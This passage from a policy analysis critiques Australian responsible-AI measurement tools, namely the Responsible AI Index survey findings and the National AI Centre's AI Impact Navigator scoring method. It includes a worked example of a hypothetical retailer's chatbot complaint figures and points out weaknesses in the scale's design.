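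The 78% and 29% that Husic quoted came from a similar comparison in the 2024 report, which put the "say-do" gap at 49 points. The first is managers' average agreement with eight statements about their organisation's AI, and the second is the average adoption of practices meant to match them. Some were poor matches. For example, Fifth Quadrant paired complying with privacy and security rules (84% agreed) with having reported security vulnerabilities (31%), but a company can comply without having found a vulnerability to report.

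Fifth Quadrant asked about the same eight statements again in 2025, and applying the old calculation to the new answers gives a gap of 51 points, compared with 49 before. The smaller 2025 gaps therefore don't show that managers have become more realistic. Users of the self-assessment tool were more modest, rating their ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10 on average, but they are a self-selected group.

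### Whether riskier AI gets better safeguards

In 2025 Fifth Quadrant gave the 351 organisations already using AI a risk score, with one point for each of ten "high-risk" uses. Four are technologies: computer vision, AI agents, robotics and predictive analytics. Three are internal uses in recruitment, legal and compliance work, and employee performance. The other three are changing prices, recommending products and personalising services based on customers' earlier interactions or information. Organisations with six points or more averaged 58 on the Index, and those with fewer than two averaged 34. In its post on the results, Fifth Quadrant took this as a sign that organisations adopt stronger practices when the stakes are higher.

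But the score measures how widely an organisation uses AI more than how dangerous its AI is. A company whose only AI system rejects job applicants gets one point and counts as "very low risk". A company that uses AI in many places has had more chances to adopt safeguards, and probably has more staff to run them. The same manager also answered both sets of questions, so a manager who tends to say yes would raise both scores.

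Even at face value, the result is not very reassuring. Among the organisations with the most high-risk uses of AI, 59% had reviewed their data and algorithms for bias, but only about half took the basic steps of assessing their AI's impact on the people it affects (51%) and testing it regularly (49%).

ASIC's evidence partly supports Fifth Quadrant's reading. Of the ten firms that made significant use of AI, eight had relatively mature governance, compared with four of the 13 that used it little. ASIC had expected a clearer match between AI use and mature governance, and was most worried about the two heavy users whose governance lagged. About ten months after one firm launched a model to score credit applicants, its own internal report described the model as a "black box". The firm kept using the model for several more months and still planned to expand its use of AI.

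The review also suggests that firms are often late to strengthen their governance. Fourteen of the 23 firms planned to use more AI, and only one of them appeared to have strengthened its governance first. The others were strengthening theirs at the same time or still planning to.

### Whether responsible AI raises productivity

Fifth Quadrant asked managers how far AI had achieved various outcomes for their organisation, and 30% said it had fully achieved better productivity and use of resources. The question covered all the AI their organisations used, whether or not they used it responsibly. The executive summary correctly credits the gains to AI, but Fifth Quadrant's press release says that 30% of organisations "report productivity gains from responsible AI", which the survey did not find. *Discover your responsible AI maturity*, on the government's business website, repeats the stronger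 claim and tells small organisations that the Index shows "even small steps can lead to" greater productivity.

A correlation in the survey fits this claim. 47% of Leading organisations reported the full productivity gain, compared with 25% of Emerging ones. But Leading organisations also used about six types of AI technology instead of two, and more of them had years of experience with it. Causation could also run the other way, since success with AI may fund better governance. Small improvements in governance don't seem to help with revenue. Only 16% of Developing organisations said AI had fully achieved higher revenue, profit or cash flow, compared with 25% of Emerging ones, which had less than half as many practices in place.

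Fifth Quadrant also asked organisations with AI standards or guidelines what they had gained from them, and 52% named higher operational efficiency and lower risk. This figure is better because it is at least about responsible AI, although it still reflects managers' impressions.

Such impressions may be based on little measurement. In the Governance Institute of Australia's *2025 AI Deployment and Governance Survey Report*, which the NAIC supported, 93% of respondents said they could not effectively measure the return on their AI initiatives. Managers who can't measure their overall return on AI are unlikely to know how much of it came from using AI responsibly.

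## Using the AI Impact Navigator to rate and report a company's AI

The Responsible AI Index counts how many of 45 steps an organisation takes to manage its AI. A company could take all of them and still run a system that gives customers wrong answers. The AI Impact Navigator is meant to reveal such effects. The National AI Centre's guide to the method, *The AI Impact Navigator* (2024), aims to move companies from internal governance measures to public reporting of how their AI affects customers, workers, communities and the environment.

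### Who made it, and for whom

The NAIC developed the Navigator with CSIRO's Data61 and a think tank called Responsible AI at Scale. According to CSIRO's *NAIC Think Tanks*, the group first met in September 2023, and its chair was Judy Slatyer, an experienced chief executive and company director. Members came from listed companies, industry networks, and consumer and human rights bodies, so consumers were represented, which they aren't among the Responsible AI Network's partners. The guide's description of the group doesn't mention unions, although a quarter of the survey is about the workforce.

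The AI Impact Navigator is intended for chief executives, directors, business owners and anyone else who leads a company's use of AI. Much of the content suits large listed companies best. Its suggested measures include whether the company's top ten investors look at its responsible AI metrics and whether an ethics committee assesses its uses of AI. A plumbing business with a booking chatbot has no such investors or committee, and the survey has no "not applicable" option.

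Companies could also use the Navigator to carry out Guardrail 10 of the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which covers engaging stakeholders. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had closely aligned the other nine guardrails with the mandatory rules it was then proposing, but not the tenth, so following it would probably have stayed voluntary even if those rules had gone ahead.

### Twenty indicators and a five-point scale

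A company rates itself using the National AI Centre's *AI Impact Navigator Survey*, which has four dimensions with five indicators each. The table shows a shortened version of one indicator from each dimension.

| Dimension | One of its five indicators | An example measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective AI and community impact | The company monitors and responds to what communities think of its AI | Community sentiment over time, by type of customer or group |
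| Customer experience and consumer rights | Customers can complain easily and get a fair, timely answer | Customers' satisfaction with how the company resolved AI-related complaints |
| Workforce and productivity | Employees have the skills, confidence and tools to adopt AI | Percentage of the workforce that takes relevant training |
| Social licence and corporate transparency | The company includes AI-related emissions in its net zero calculations | Percentage of AI vendors evaluated on environmental criteria |

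Only one of the 20 indicators is mainly about the environment. Three are mainly about commercial success: return on investment, a competitive customer experience, and higher profits for shareholders.

For each indicator, the company chooses a rating, gives its reasons and notes how it measures its progress. The ratings are:

1. **Poor:** understanding and delivery of AI impact are inadequate.
2. **Fair:** understanding, delivery and measurement are progressing but inconsistent.
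3. **Good:** all three are positive and consistent.
4. **Very good:** all three are very positive, and the company verifies its impact but does not disclose it.
5. **Excellent:** understanding and delivery are very positive, and the company both verifies its impact and discloses it publicly.

Each dimension is therefore scored from 5 to 25, and the whole survey from 20 to 100. A survey total of 20 to 47 means lower readiness, 48 to 67 medium, 68 to 87 higher, and 88 or more "best practice". For a single dimension, medium starts at 12, higher at 17 and best practice at 22.

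### One company's cycle

The NAIC calls the process Plan, Act, Adapt, and suggests that companies return to the survey regularly, for example every quarter. A hypothetical furniture retailer with 300 staff could use it to learn what effect its AI assistant is having. The assistant already answers customers' questions about deliveries and refunds. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Applying and adopting the standard through examples* instead describes an invented company, NewCo, that launches an off-the-shelf chatbot alongside a new product. NewCo's head of sales consults stakeholders and tests the chatbot with a planned discount.

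To plan, the retailer forms a team from customer service, IT, legal and human resources. The chief operating officer leads it, because the NAIC wants a captain senior enough to make decisions. The team also invites an adviser from a consumer group. When the team looks for evidence on complaints, it finds that nobody records which ones involve the assistant, so it chooses a 2. Nobody has estimated the AI's emissions either, so it chooses a 1 for that. The total is 46, just inside the lower band.

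The executives make complaints the priority and endorse an implementation plan. The retailer will add a button that connects customers to a person, label every complaint about the assistant, and aim to resolve each one within three working days. Staff read the previous quarter's complaints for a baseline and find that the company resolved 45% of those about the assistant within three working days. The team will also check a random sample of 400 refund conversations for wrong advice.

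In the National AI Centre's form for this step, *The AI Impact Navigator Implementation Plan*, the instructions cover what the company plans to do and what it expects to change, but the blank boxes have the wrong headings, which belong to the later report, such as "What did you do?" The retailer should still write down its expected result and its measures at this step, because if it waits until the end, it can pick whichever figure happened to improve.

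Three months later, the team repeats the survey. The retailer now resolves 90% of complaints about the assistant within three days. An outside auditor confirms the figure and the retailer publishes it, so the team raises the complaints indicator from 2 to 5. It raises another indicator from 2 to 3 because the retailer now explains the assistant's limits more clearly. But the assistant gave wrong refund advice in 20 of the 400 sampled conversations, so the team lowers the rating for protecting consumer rights from 2 to 1.

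| Dimension | First survey | Second survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective AI and community impact | 11 | 11 |
| Customer experience and consumer rights | 12 | 15 |
| Workforce and productivity | 13 | 13 |
| Social licence and corporate transparency | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **46 (lower)** | **49 (medium)** |

The retailer has moved up a band, but its most important finding is the 5% error rate. If customers ask the assistant 10,000 refund questions a quarter, it gets about 500 wrong.

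The cycle ends with a published account, based on the template in the National AI Centre's *The AI Impact Navigator Impact Story* (2024). The template has four questions: what the context was, what the company did, how it knew this worked, and what it will do next. According to the tips, a company should say when it isn't sure and explain whether the effects varied between people. The template has no box for the survey scores, so a company can publish its account without them.

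The template also includes a question about how the company can be sure that AI played a positive role. The retailer can't answer that from its complaint figures, since the improvement may have come from the staff behind the new button. It could send a random tenth of refund questions straight to staff and compare their error rate with the assistant's. The NAIC doesn't suggest such a comparison in its templates, but without one a company can easily credit AI in its Impact Story with a change that had another cause.

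### What it takes to reach each band

Some sets of ratings show how the totals work:

| Ratings | Total | Band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 on every indicator | 60 | Medium |
| 4 on every indicator | 80 | Higher |
| 5 on eight indicators, 4 on the other twelve | 88 | Best practice |
| 5 on eighteen indicators, 1 on complaints and emissions | 92 | Best practice |

A company that verifies nothing can score at most 3 on each indicator and 60 in total. In theory, this is stricter than the Index, which gives half credit for plans.

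A company that verifies all its impact but discloses none of it scores at most 80. To get to 88 it has to disclose something. For a company with no rating below 3, the sum is:

**Total = 80 + number of 5s − number of 3s**

To reach the top band, a company therefore needs at least eight 5s, plus another 5 for each indicator it scores at 3. This requires public disclosure, but on as few as eight of the 20 indicators, which the company chooses. It could publish its results on staff training and return on investment and keep its complaints data private.

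The last row of the table shows that the Navigator has the same weakness as the Index, because good ratings can make up for very bad ones. A company with no proper way to handle complaints and no idea of its AI's emissions can still reach "best practice". *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (2026) proposes a different design in its framework for rating how AI affects software businesses. Its scores are non-compensatory, so strengths elsewhere can't hide a critical weakness, and it reports the quality of the evidence separately from the result. That framework still needs testing on real companies, but a Navigator user can borrow both ideas by listing every rating of 1 or 2 beside the total and noting how good the evidence for each rating is.

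### Problems with the ratings

Each rating from 1 to 5 combines understanding, delivery and measurement, and one of these can improve while another gets worse. After sampling conversations, the retailer understands its refund problem better and measures it properly, but the advice itself is poor. Separate ratings for the three would show that difference, which is lost in a single number.

The wording of the scale also discourages honest reporting. Every rating from 3 upwards requires "positive" or "very positive" delivery of AI impact. The more natural reading is that the impact itself must be good, though a company might take the words to mean that it handled a bad result well. If the impact itself must be good, the retailer gains nothing on the consumer rights indicator by having an auditor confirm its error rate and publishing it. Had it never checked the conversations, it would have kept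 its 2, one point more than it scored. Yet the National AI Centre says in the same guide that regular reporting is crucial "especially when outcomes are negative".

The middle of the scale also doesn't distinguish a company that publishes unverified results from one that publishes nothing, since neither can claim more than a 3. A company can give itself a 4 for telling the public how it uses AI, even if it discloses nothing about the effects.

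The NAIC is inconsistent about what verification means. The guide's instructions require a company to have its impact "independently verified" for an "excellent" rating. The key to the ratings uses only the words "we verify", which a company could satisfy by checking its own figures. The separate survey form contains only the looser wording, so a team that downloads just the form never sees the stricter requirement. The guide also gives no standard for the check and doesn't specify who is qualified to do it.

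This matters most for a company that wants to publish its rating. The National AI Centre's longer guidance of October 2025 warns that the Australian Consumer Law may apply to misleading statements about how an AI system performs. A retailer that advertises "best practice" based on its own assessment takes a risk that an outside audit would reduce.

Many of the example measures count activities rather than effects. The same guidance defines impact metrics as measures of an AI system's broader effects on users, groups and society, so the number of projects with an environmental impact statement is not an impact metric. None of the five example measures for the emissions indicator is an amount of electricity, water or carbon. In the workforce dimension, the discussion questions cover job losses, but no example measure counts them. One workforce measure, the number of times people intervene in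 an automated process, is hard to interpret because a high figure could mean careful supervision or a system that keeps failing.

Some examples are better. User testing can show whether people understand what a company tells them about its AI, and a satisfaction score can show whether a complaints process works for its users. Companies may also choose their own measures, as the retailer did with its error rate. But a company that relies on the examples could finish the survey without learning whether its AI helped or harmed anyone.

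The NAIC anticipated some of this criticism. Its guide describes as a "big insight" that metrics are most useful when they prompt critical discussion and action, even if they are not perfectly measurable. The NAIC says it saw "transformational conversations" when teams from different parts of a company assessed themselves honestly. This is a good argument for using the survey as a meeting agenda. Having to justify a rating led the retailer to discover that nobody was tracking complaints about its assistant, and a rough scale was enough for that. The argument is weaker as a defence of a total out of 100 with a band called "best practice", which outsiders will take as a measurement. The guide gives no examples or figures from those conversations, so it is unclear what changed after them.

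### Whether companies use it

No company seems to have published an Impact Story or publicly said it uses the Navigator since its release in October 2024. There doesn't seem to be an independent evaluation. Werner's article for the AI audit firm BABL AI, *Australia’s NAIC Launches AI Impact Navigator to Drive Responsible and Transparent AI* (2024), describes the method without judging it. APO's policy library entry, *The AI Impact Navigator*, is a summary.

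Companies may be using the Navigator privately, since every step except the last can be done internally and the guide doesn't ask them to send their ratings to the NAIC. But its purpose was to get companies to report in public, and there is no visible sign so far that it has.

The NAIC does not appear to have updated the Navigator since replacing the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, and the guide still refers to the old guardrails. When the NAIC published the replacement guidance in October 2025, it promised to expand its tools over the following 12 months. The guidance doesn't mention the Navigator, and its web page lists other tools and templates but not the Navigator. A company can still fit the Navigator into the new framework, because 11 of the 16 steps under Guardrail 10 now fall at least partly under the second essential practice, understanding impacts and planning accordingly.

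The NAIC's newer advice, *Understand your impact* on ai.gov.au, is much simpler. It is a six-step checklist, with no score or public report, for companies to use before adopting an AI tool or expanding its use. The company defines what the AI will do, identifies and consults the people it may affect, considers the possible outcomes, judges how serious they could be, assesses how likely they are, and puts safeguards in place.

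The checklist covers how bad a mistake would be, which the Navigator's scale leaves out. In the NAIC's example, a chatbot that gives wrong information about clothing stock causes inconvenience, while the same error about prescription medicine could harm someone. The companies using these two chatbots could give themselves the same rating under the Navigator.

For most small businesses, the checklist is a better choice than the Navigator. A larger company can use the checklist before launch and the Navigator's survey questions as prompts once the system is running. It should publish a few measures of real effects, such as wrong answers, unresolved complaints or jobs lost, whether or not they are flattering. The total score out of 100 adds little to these figures.
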